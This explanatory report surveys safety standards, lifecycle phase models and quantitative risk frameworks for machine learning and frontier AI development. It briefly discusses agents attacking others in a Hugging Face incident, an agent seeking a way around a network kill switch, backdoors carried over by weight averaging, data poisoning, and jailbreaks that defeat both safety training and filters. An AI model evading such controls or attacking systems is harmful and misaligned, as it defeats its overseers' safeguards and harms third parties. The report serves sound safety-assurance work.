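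Even careful tracing from requirements to code cannot correct a requirement that is wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, flight control software followed an unsafe specification and repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

### Adapting the standards to machine learning

Machine learning makes specification even harder, because part of the specification exists only as training data. Four documents adapt the older standards to this problem.

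The most general is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a process for producing evidence with standard patterns for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The process has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment.

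At each stage the developer produces specified outputs and uses them to fill in part of the argument. In data management, for instance, it has to state what the data must contain, justify those requirements and check the data against them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and counted 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

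AMLAS therefore prescribes arguments and outputs more than tools. The developer chooses the learning algorithm, performance measures and pass marks. CRISP-ML(Q) is similar, but AMLAS focuses the evidence on safety and calls for the developer to justify its choices.

AMLAS also has a narrow scope. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that it covers offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before use, and that its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. A requirement that a model not deceive its operators would be hard to express in those terms. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that AMLAS concentrates on development and that people must fill in its argument templates by hand, which may not work well for large systems.

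The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down for each of its parts. This undermines the requirements tracing that DO-178C demands. EASA responds with learning assurance, which requires evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished software.

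The agency arranges the work in a W. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements through design to code and back up through tests. A joint project adapted this cycle to neural networks in 2020. The first half of the W covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model. The second half covers installing the model on the aircraft's computer and verifying it again there, because converting it for different hardware can change its behavior. A separate step is an independent check that the team handled the data and training properly.

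EASA's 2024 guidance adjusts its objectives to the risk of the application, but EASA did not consider it definitive or detailed. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance covers reinforcement learning and systems that act with little human involvement.

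In the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) works alongside ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, such as when a camera performs poorly in fog. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 continues to cover the rest.

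*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises the lifecycle. The developer starts a safety argument and sets requirements for the AI system, then moves on to data, model development and testing, repeating steps as it learns more. These requirements draw on the system's intended functions, the range of inputs, safety analysis and any weaknesses discovered in operation.

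ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how to turn the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes the manufacturer has already done this. An engineer who knows how many crashes are tolerable still does not know how often a camera may miss a pedestrian, since a later frame or another sensor may catch the mistake.

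Large language models fit the specification less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds only a few short sections on value alignment and judges the existing solutions incomplete for language models in vehicles. It also separates the model provider's work from that of the company that installs the model. The carmaker knows the hazards of a late steering command, but the model was trained by the provider, without a particular car in mind.

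ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, addresses AI in safety functions across industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs extra measures to meet the aims of those standards, and technology for which no known measures are enough. It also considers how the AI is used, because an AI tool that helps an engineer write code poses a different problem from a model that applies a car's brakes.

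TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a developer could conform to. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to add them. In July 2026, Lundteigen said the work of turning the report into a formal standard was still in progress.

### ETSI's security baseline

Unlike these documents, ETSI EN 304 223 explicitly covers generative AI. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it in December 2025, and IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* gives the standard's publication date as 15 January 2026. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) arranges 13 principles in five phases.

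| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | Identify, track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
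| Secure maintenance | Maintain updates and mitigations; monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle breaks down into specific provisions. The specification that preceded the standard had 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) cite a US catalogue of about 1,000 controls for general cybersecurity. They found no equivalent for AI at the time. ETSI's list is much shorter, but a companion document explains how to assess whether a system meets it.

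A baseline sets the same minimum for every system in its scope, however dangerous the system is, whereas an integrity level rises with the harm a failure could cause. The developers of a small customer service model and of a model that can find new software flaws could start from the same 13 principles.

ETSI also focuses mainly on attacks against AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples in the training data. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were the attackers. Securing the infrastructure and monitoring behaviour would still have been relevant, but a company could protect its model well against outsiders and still leave it able to attack others.

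### Whether the standards transfer to frontier models

The case against applying IEC 61508 or DO-178C to frontier models is strong. Both standards depend on a complete statement of what the system should do. Ee and colleagues observe that the capabilities, uses and risks of general-purpose systems are hard to identify fully, and a company can't set an integrity level for a hazard it hasn't identified. An integrity level also belongs to a particular safety function, whereas the same frontier model may both write code and answer medical questions.

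DO-178C also calls for tracing code to requirements. Engineers can read the program that runs a model, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned weights, and nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. Measuring how much code the tests exercise is also much less useful for a model, because almost any prompt runs nearly all of the program.

Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. She argues that a trained system can hardly provide some of the properties the standard calls for, including a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour.

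In the 1980s, many engineers raised similar objections to programmable controllers. Software was less transparent than wired relays, its faults could stay hidden for years, and anyone could easily change it. IEC 61508 was part of the industry's answer, but engineers made software acceptable partly by restricting it. ABB's safety controllers, for instance, don't allow loops in safety functions written in one of their programming languages. A frontier developer can't simplify its model in the same way without losing the general ability that people pay for.

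The more promising reply is that the developer can apply the standards to what surrounds the model. The developer could treat the model as the equipment that needs protection and add separate safety functions, such as a switch that cuts an agent's network access when the agent contacts an unapproved address. Because the switch can have a single function, a short specification and readable code, the developer could give it an integrity level and trace its code. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 trials without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands.

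That figure would hold only if the trials resembled the real demands. An agent looking for a way around the switch may try a route that the tests missed, and failure rates based on ordinary use do not account for an opponent. The original objections apply fully if the safety function is itself a language model, such as one that monitors another model's reasoning.

Rules about tools transfer quite well to frontier AI development. EASA proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its job, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, people who rely on the output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. The same rule could apply to the models that helped supervise GPT-6 Astra's training. OpenAI would have to either check these models' judgements independently or show that the models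 were reliable enough for the job.

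## Where to draw the phases in frontier development

Lifecycle standards usually schedule required checks, including those on AI tools, by naming a phase of development. The choice of phases therefore affects when developers check a model and which work they never check.

Five lists of life-cycle phases show the range of choices. The OECD drafted a general list, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in the preface to its AI Risk Management Framework. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology, includes an example life cycle. The Australian government organises its technical standard for public agencies around the list in *AI system lifecycle*. OpenAI described its own process in 2022. In 2023, Ee and colleagues compared the OECD and OpenAI lists and wrote one for frontier AI.

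| Work | OECD and NIST | ISO/IEC 22989 | Australian government | OpenAI (2022) | Ee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan and design | Inception | Discover: design | Initial development | Plan scope and design architecture |
| Data | Collect and process data | Design and development | Discover: data | Initial development | Collect and process data |
| Training | Build and use model | Design and development | Discover: train | Alignment | Train and align model |
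| Testing | Verify and validate | Verification and validation | Discover: evaluate | Evaluation and iterative development | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
| Release | Deploy and use | Deployment | Operate: integrate, deploy | Deployment and ongoing evaluation | Staged deployment |
| Use | Operate and monitor | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation | Operate: monitor | Deployment and ongoing evaluation; downstream assessment | Operate and monitor |
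| Retirement | No phase | Retirement | Retire: decommission | No phase | No phase |

The lists are similar, but some of the differences matter for frontier models. OpenAI's list, as Ee and colleagues summarise it, goes from sourcing data to fine-tuning, with no entry for pre-training. A rule tied to those phases would not apply during pre-training, the most expensive part of the work.

Only two of the lists include retirement, which carries its own risks. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers may be able to extract data from a retired model's weights, and that old access keys may still work.

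The OECD list best fits an organisation installing a system for a known purpose. Its release phase, for example, includes checking that the new system works with older ones and managing changes in the organisation. These steps are useful to a hospital buying diagnostic software, but they offer little to a company deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

### What Ee and colleagues added

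Ee and colleagues kept the OECD's six phases and rewrote their contents for large general-purpose models. A mistake in the planning phase could waste a costly training run. In this phase, the developer writes down the capabilities it expects the model to have, asks outside experts to review its safety plans and, if possible, states how the model must behave before work may continue.

Because a general-purpose model has too many uses to test in advance, they also call for extensive testing and a gradual release. The developer starts with trusted parties, repeats its risk assessment before each significant step, and must be willing not to release the model. If testing reveals a serious harm that the developer can't adequately reduce, it may have to delay the release and warn others so they can prepare.

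They also added alignment, which the OECD list does not mention, and put it in the same phase as pre-training because alignment methods were still changing. At the time, OpenAI was using human feedback, while Anthropic was using feedback from another AI system. This choice looks weaker now that so much of a model's ability comes from post-training, because one phase covers both building the base model and most of the later gains.

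Batzolis and colleagues divide development into more stages, starting a new one whenever there is a material change in who could attack, what they could reach, or how they could reach it. Supervised fine-tuning and alignment are separate stages because the people who curate the examples could corrupt fine-tuning, while the people who rank the model's answers could corrupt alignment. The developer therefore needs different safeguards for each.

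Ee and colleagues also argued for a "shift left", a term from software security for moving safety work towards the start of a project. They observed that most policy proposals in 2023 focused on testing models and fixing any problems found. They expected that approach to become harder as models grew more powerful and complex.

They argue for addressing faults early, partly because faults are easier to fix before other work depends on them and partly because some are almost permanent. Developers can't reliably remove knowledge from a trained model, so it may be better to filter research on enhancing pathogens out of the training data. Filtering is imperfect too, since a model may work out some of the missing information from what remains.

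Shifting left is difficult because developers know least about a model at the start. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that it is often hard to predict what capabilities a model will have or how it will fail. Early work can therefore reduce known hazards, but developers will still have to discover others by testing.

Ee and colleagues admit that a division into phases can leave out activities that span several of them, such as protection against insiders, openness about a model's limits, and reviews of whether the safeguards work. If a standard lists security only under training, nobody may be responsible for the weights once training ends. They recommend using a lifecycle alongside a list of functions, such as those in NIST's framework, so that someone is responsible for these activities throughout.

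They also warn that a lifecycle centres on the developer's own work. Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4, for example, outside programmers began using it to build autonomous agents. This was an important change in how people used the model, but it was not a phase of OpenAI's development.

### A line or a loop

Software security has two ways to order the same activities. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Microsoft made mandatory for its teams in the early 2000s, moves in sequence through requirements, design, implementation, verification and release. Developers receive security training before the first phase, and a team responds to incidents after the last. The 2010 version assigned 16 practices to these steps.

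DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations, became popular in the early 2010s. It is a continuous loop in which teams release small changes often, automate many of the checks, and use what they learn from monitoring to plan the next change.

Under the SDL, a developer testing whether a model resists jailbreaks would run the test during verification, fix the problems and then release the model. In a DevSecOps loop, the developer would run the test automatically on each new version, and could add a jailbreak found through monitoring to the test within days.

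The linear order makes it clear when someone has to approve the work, but it is slow for a product that changes every week. The DevSecOps loop handles frequent changes better, but Ee and colleagues found it less prescriptive and not yet well defined, so an outsider would find it harder to tell whether a company had followed it. Microsoft itself later cut its list to 12 practices and stopped assigning them to phases.

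Agent developers differ in the same way. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), Microsoft's guidance for agents covers discovery, experimentation, build, deployment and operation, while LangChain, which makes software for building agents, connects building, testing, deployment and monitoring in a feedback loop.

Frontier development probably needs both. Pre-training is long, expensive and hard to undo, so it suits a formal approval at the start. Post-training and product updates happen far more often, so requiring a full linear review of each one would either stop the work or turn the review into a formality.

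### One model with several branches

The following invented example shows how a model's development can depart from even the most suitable of the five lists.

| Month | What happens | Nearest phase in the list by Ee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | A company pre-trains a base model. It adds data until March and tests the unfinished model every few weeks. | Data, training and evaluation at once |
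| May | Three teams start from the base model. They train an assistant, a coding agent and a cybersecurity model. | Training, three times |
| June | Staff use the coding agent to write software for the assistant's training. | None |
| July | Engineers give the coding agent new scaffolding, so it can direct helper agents and work for days. Its weights stay the same. | None |
| August | The company releases the assistant, first to 50 customers. | Staged deployment |
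| October | The company retrains the assistant on users' conversations and averages its weights with the coding agent's. | Operation and training at once |

From January to April, three phases overlap. Ee and colleagues note that evaluation may overlap with training, but a company could still read their list as permission to delay testing until the base model is finished. The 2025 standards profile recommends testing during development, after each increase in computing power, data or model size, and increasing computing power no more than about threefold at each step. A developer planning a 27-fold increase would therefore test at three and nine times the original computing power, as well as at the end.

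By May, the company has three branches of the base model to assess instead of a single model. A test of the base model can't settle whether the cybersecurity model is safe, because the extra training is meant to change what the model can do. Testing all three branches every month from May to October, with and without scaffolding, would take 36 rounds of tests. The company would probably test some versions fully and base its arguments about the rest on those results, as Anthropic did for its smaller models.

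Batzolis and colleagues describe two more ways a descendant can differ from a model that passed its tests. A model may behave well at full precision but differently after compression, and averaging the weights of two models can carry a hidden backdoor from one into the other. The October update involves the second risk, and it also allows data poisoning because users' conversations become training data.

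The company therefore needs a record of which model came from which. If someone finds a fault in the coding agent in November, the company can see from the record that the assistant may have it too.

Keeping such a record is much harder if the company publishes the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that modified versions become difficult to trace as they spread. It recommends analysing the risks before development, before release and continuously after release. The first analysis focuses on decisions that the developer can't revise once the weights are public.

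**Use before release.** The coding agent is at work in June, but the company hasn't released it by October. None of the five lists has a separate phase for internal use, although models have already caused incidents during it. The closest phase is staged deployment, which consists of pilots and private tests with trusted parties. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. It recommends a risk report, with an argument that internal use is safe, whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

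The June work also involves two models in different phases. The coding agent is in operation, and the software it writes is used in the assistant's training. A flaw in that software could affect the assistant even if the assistant's own team followed every step of its lifecycle.

**More capability without retraining.** The July change adds no training compute, data or parameters, so the 2025 profile's rule for testing would not apply to it. But an agent that can work for days and direct helpers may do things it could not do in June. The continuous validation and re-evaluation stages in ISO/IEC 22989 come closest to covering this change, but the company would still have to recognise new scaffolding as a reason to use them.

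### Phase models written for agents

Several lists from 2026 deal with this last problem by treating the whole agent, including its tools, permissions and instructions, as the thing under development. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) divides an agent's life into design, deployment, operation and evolution. Evolution includes changes to prompts, workflows and skills (reusable packages of instructions). The paper recommends that developers review such changes, track versions and check that whatever worked before still works. Under this list, the July scaffolding would count as a new version.

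*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) uses six phases, from specification to operations, and explains why deployment and operations should be separate. Someone may install a tool once, but the agent can keep using it over many sessions while its permissions change. A check at installation would miss a permission added a month later.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) divides the lifecycle into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. It distinguishes the stage in which a failure appears from the stage that made it possible. If an agent deletes the wrong folder during operation, the cause may be that an engineer gave it access to the whole disk at deployment. Retraining the agent might make the mistake rarer, while narrower access would limit the damage whatever the agent did.

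*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) adds decision gates. An agent starts as a draft, has to pass tests and get a person's approval before publication, and is due for another evaluation if seven days pass without one. In a trial with six agents, those built on Amazon's Nova Pro model were approved but not published. They scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the required 0.70, though they had done better on single questions. The trial was very small, with five prompts per agent in the first evaluation, and a helpfulness score doesn't measure whether an agent is dangerous. The weekly deadline is still useful because it applies even when nobody notices that the agent has changed.

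These lists mostly start from an existing model, so they cover little of pre-training. Longer lists cover more but are harder to use. Batzolis and colleagues list 32 stages, plus 12 for operations and nine governance categories, which makes 53 points where a company could ask questions. They suggest companies begin with just four layers: data, model, distribution and application. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes at least 15 stages, then groups them into five to analyse threats.

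### Which phases governance documents cover

Laws and standards appear to pay more attention to the later phases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts, as of 23 March 2026. A language model rated how thoroughly each document covered various subjects, including the OECD's six phases. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which used the results, describes a three-point scale on which the top score requires clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description.

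The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents mention risks most often for deployment and for operation and monitoring, and less often for data collection and processing. A few risks, including security, privacy and lack of transparency, appear in all six phases. Societal risks and risks specific to frontier AI tend to get less attention or appear in only a few phases. The researchers conclude that current governance favours later controls over early intervention.

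This result warrants caution. Most of the documents come from the United States. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an earlier pilot with over 950 documents and lists public administration among the sectors with the most coverage. Government agencies often buy AI systems instead of building them, so rules written for agencies would naturally concern use more than training data. The number of mentions is also a poor measure of strictness, since one binding rule on data could matter more than many passing references to deployment.

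The ratings are uncertain too. In the pilot, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model tends to find coverage where a document merely uses governance language. A systematic validation study is still under way. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a blog summary of the April 2026 update by learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that the model has trouble telling deployment from operation and often applies both too broadly. If so, the errors could exaggerate the lead of the two highest-ranked phases.

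Batzolis and colleagues found a related pattern by a different method, sorting 33 provisions from NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation. Of the 11 that apply to data and model development, ten shape decisions, such as what data to use. The other 22 apply from the model's handover for distribution onwards, and all of them require evidence, such as documents, logs or incident reports.

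This suggests that the rules address early decisions but require less proof of how developers made them. Batzolis and colleagues go further, saying that enforcement is absent in the early layers. That seems too strong, since their own table places the EU AI Act's data governance rules in those layers. They acknowledge that other analysts might sort some provisions differently.

### Whether to assess each phase separately

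In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise proposals for safety cases that cover only pre-training or focus on the decision to deploy. They argue that in older safety-critical industries, a safety case follows a system from the start of development until retirement, because early and late decisions affect each other.

They compare frontier models with aircraft, where tests are only part of the evidence of safety. A developer that examines a model only shortly before release can say it found no serious problem, but not that it designed the model safely.

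For example, a model learns about biological weapons from pre-training data, post-training makes it less likely to share that knowledge, and filters catch some of the requests that get through. The pre-training team might leave the data in because it expects post-training to deal with the risk, while the post-training team expects the filters to catch whatever it misses. Each team could pass its own assessment even if the combined safeguards were too weak.

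There is also a good case for separate phases. A company has to decide whether to start a training run long before it has any evidence from deployment. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed, and Ee and colleagues value phases partly because they draw attention to these decisions. Separate phases also make it easier to assign responsibility and to choose the right safeguard, since fine-tuning and alignment, for example, face different attacks.

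The two positions are closer than they seem, because Feakins and colleagues mainly object to treating a single phase as if it could be safe by itself. Their example argument has separate branches for controls during development, during deployment and after deployment, all supporting one claim about the whole system.

A standard could therefore require a check in each phase and have the developer add the results, and the assumptions behind them, to one continuing argument. In the invented example, the company might approve the coding agent for internal use in June on the assumption that it can work for only an hour without supervision. The new scaffolding makes that assumption false in July, so the approval would lapse until the company reassessed the agent.

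## The risk process that repeats in every phase

The company in the invented example can reassess its coding agent in July by repeating the procedure it used to approve the agent in June. ISO 31000 (2018) sets out this procedure as a sequence of steps, and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies it to AI. An organisation goes through the steps whenever it has a decision to make or learns something new, which can happen in any phase. Both documents offer guidance and contain no requirements for certification.

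### The ISO sequence

| Step | What the organisation does | The coding agent in July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | Defines the system and its setting, and decides how much risk is acceptable | Includes the helper agents and tools; sets a limit on break-ins to outside systems |
| Identification | Looks for sources of risk, possible events, consequences and existing controls | Lists the ways an agent that works for days could reach outside systems |
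| Analysis | Estimates likelihood and severity | Tests the agent and estimates how often it would break in, and at what cost |
| Evaluation | Compares the estimate with the criteria | Finds that the risk is above the limit |
| Treatment | Reduces the risk and assesses what remains | Restricts network access and repeats the analysis |
| Monitoring and review | Checks whether the estimate and the controls still hold | Reads the logs and starts again if the scaffolding changes |

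The organisation also consults other people and keeps records throughout. It sets the criteria first because a company that has already seen its test results could pick a limit that its model happens to meet.

ISO/IEC 23894 mainly adds material specific to AI. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, the standard lists sources of risk such as a complex environment, lack of transparency, or technology that isn't ready for the intended use. It recommends learning from incidents with similar systems and from expert interviews, and it calls for the organisation to allow for the possibility that controls fail.

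*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) criticises ISO 31000 for focusing more on risks to the organisation than to society. For example, a developer could insure itself against lawsuits over a cyberattack, which would protect its finances without making the attack less likely. Ziosi and colleagues therefore leave out risk treatments that don't reduce harm.

### Unsolved problems at each step

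Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems across the sequence. They attribute nearly half to a poor fit between frontier AI and established risk management, and about a third to organisations not applying agreed practices. Most of the rest reflect a lack of scientific consensus. A developer that followed the ISO sequence more diligently would therefore solve only some of them.

The scope is hard to define because customers fine-tune a model and combine it with other software, and there is no standard way to list these dependencies or decide who is responsible for each. Criteria are also a problem because many developers measure marginal risk, the change from some baseline, instead of total risk. Their baselines differ, and include human performance, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the previous one, the risk can more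 than double after eight releases, even though every release passes its own comparison.

To identify risks, engineers in other industries often use a hazard and operability study, in which they ask what would happen if a quantity such as flow or pressure were zero, too high or too low. A general-purpose model has no short list of quantities to vary in this way. Developers concentrate on what the model can do and examine its tools, access and setting less systematically. Incident databases help only a little because many depend on voluntary reports and may favour events that attracted publicity.

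In the analysis step, developers rely mostly on capability tests, whose scores are not estimates of risk. A model that can find software flaws causes harm only if someone uses it against a target whose defences fail. Tests may also understate what a model can do if testers allow fewer attempts or weaker tools than real users have. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to combine test results with incident reports, usage data and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm.

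When developers evaluate risks, they usually accept or reject each one separately. Their frameworks rarely explain how to judge the total risk, and it isn't clear how to add, for example, financial losses from cyberattacks to a loss of privacy.

Risk treatment depends on evidence that safeguards work, and many are too new to have a track record. Unlearning, for example, suppresses a model's dangerous knowledge in most situations, but a determined user can often recover it with clever prompts or further training.

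Monitoring is difficult because the relevant information is split among several parties. The developer can see how customers call its model, the customers know what their applications do with the answers, and a victim may know only about the harm. Incident reporting is mostly voluntary outside the EU, so it is possible that no one combines this information.

### Organising the work by purpose

An organisation may stop repeating the ISO sequence when a project gets busy or its manager leaves. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) addresses this by setting requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess its risks at planned intervals, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also determine its role, such as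 producer, provider or customer, and a frontier developer may be both producer and provider.

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than ISO 31000 because an outside body can certify an organisation against it. But the organisation still sets its own risk criteria, so a certificate, like a claim of conformity to ISO/IEC 5338, doesn't show that the risk is low.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) groups the work into four functions:

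- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and supports the other three.
- Map covers the system's purpose and setting, the people it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure covers tests and other ways of assessing and tracking risks.
- Manage covers decisions about which risks to treat, the treatment itself and the response to incidents.

All four apply in every phase, but the tasks differ. Before the company approves the coding agent for internal use, it maps what the agent can reach, measures how it behaves and manages the risk by restricting the agent. It also decides who may give the approval, which is part of govern. After release, mapping might mean finding out what customers have connected to the agent.

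In 2023, Ee and colleagues recommended that frontier developers start with the NIST functions because these came with more detailed guidance than lifecycle models. They applied both approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made that July and found gaps in governance, pre-deployment reviews and post-deployment monitoring. They also noted that it can be difficult to tell from the functions which activities are most urgent and which threats they cover.

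Profiles can help with this by adapting the framework to a sector or technology. NIST published one for generative AI in 2024. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley publishes another for general-purpose AI (version 1.1, 2025), which recommends testing after each threefold increase in computing power. It follows NIST's structure and marks some tasks as high priority, including setting limits on unacceptable risk, identifying foreseeable misuse, testing with red teams (people who try to make the model fail or cause harm), and tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. Developers should review the results before each decision to go ahead.

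### The SaferAI framework

Neither the ISO standards nor the NIST framework specifies how strong a developer's safeguards must be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to derive the required strength from a limit on risk. The framework, written for the research organisation SaferAI, draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power.

**Setting a tolerance.** The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance combines a probability with a severity over a period of time. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

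Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. US aviation guidance allows no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

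**Modelling the risk.** The developer identifies risks from published lists and through open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody specified beforehand. They might discover that a model able to read very long prompts can acquire dangerous biological knowledge from documents a user supplies, even if it learned little biology in training. The developer then breaks each path to harm into steps and estimates the probability of each step.

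A developer can't measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe from day to day, so it uses proxies. A key risk indicator tracks how large the risk is, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must reach level 3 on an information security scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Once the developer has chosen its risk tolerance and the threshold for the risk indicator, the risk model determines the lowest acceptable value of the control indicator.

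**Treating the risk.** The developer adds safeguards until they reach the required value, and must pause development if they can't. Some safeguards protect the model from theft or keep it contained, and others limit misuse. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the developer would also need positive evidence that it won't cause harm. Campos and colleagues acknowledged in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method that could provide strong evidence of this kind.

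Each risk has an owner, a senior manager who is accountable for it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but doesn't make the risk decisions. The board oversees senior management, and independent auditors check the process. A risk register records each risk before and after treatment.

Campos and colleagues argue that developers can do most of this before the final training run, because they don't need a finished model to set the tolerance, build the risk models and choose the thresholds. Scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the size of its training run, can help them forecast which thresholds the model will cross. Starting early also helps because strong security takes a long time to build, and developers face less commercial pressure to compromise when launch is still far off.

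The argument is strong for the tolerance and security, which depend little on the model's details, but weaker for the forecast. A scaling law for pre-training would not have predicted the scaffolding that engineers added to the coding agent in July. Campos and colleagues partly allow for this by calling for further evaluations at fixed intervals as well as after increases in computing power.

### How errors in the estimate reach the safeguards

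The tolerance can be used to calculate how effective the safeguards must be. Let T be the tolerance in severe events a year, and R the number that would occur without safeguards. If the safeguards prevent a share p of these events, R(1 − p) remain. This must be no more than T, so p must be at least 1 − T/R.

Suppose T is 0.001, or one event in a thousand years, and the developer estimates that R is 0.02, or one in 50 years. The safeguards must then prevent at least 95% of events. If R is really 0.1, they must prevent at least 99%. The last column below gives the result if the developer keeps the 95% safeguards.

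| Real value of R | Share the safeguards must prevent | Events a year with 95% safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.0001 |
| 0.02 | 95% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 99.5% | 0.01 |

Safeguards that stop 99% of events let through a fifth as many as safeguards that stop 95%. A developer that underestimates R by a factor of five and settles for 95% will exceed its tolerance fivefold. It will also have collected too little evidence. By the 3/n rule, 60 test attacks without a success support a failure rate below 5%, but a rate below 1% requires 300.

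Errors in estimating how well safeguards work also matter. If safeguards prevent 90% of events instead of the estimated 95%, twice as many get through. A developer might try to reach 99% by combining two safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts, but this works only if they fail independently. Ee and colleagues describe a 1961 accident in which a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. The break-up and fall disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only the remaining switch prevented it from detonating. Similarly, a jailbreak could get past both a model's own safety training and a filter that uses a copy of the same model.

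Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among several risks. If this scenario received a tenth of the budget, T would fall to 0.0001 and the safeguards would have to prevent 99.5% of events, even on the original estimate of R. The scenario's share would shrink further if a regulator set one limit for the whole industry.

The developer must also decide which estimate to use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing the threshold with either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval. If the mean is 0.02 and the upper end is 0.1, using the upper end raises the requirement from 95% to 99%. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that someone who wants to minimise regulation might use the lower end instead. A standard that requires an estimate should therefore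 specify which figure to use.

### Recent attempts to quantify the risk

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI researchers Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to estimate risks of this sort for cyberattacks by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these factors for attackers without AI, then estimate how each would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.

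For example, if ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected annual damage is $10 million. If AI raised the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 25%, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success by 20%, the total would be almost $29 million. Because these factors are multiplied together, moderate errors in estimating them can also produce a large error in the total.

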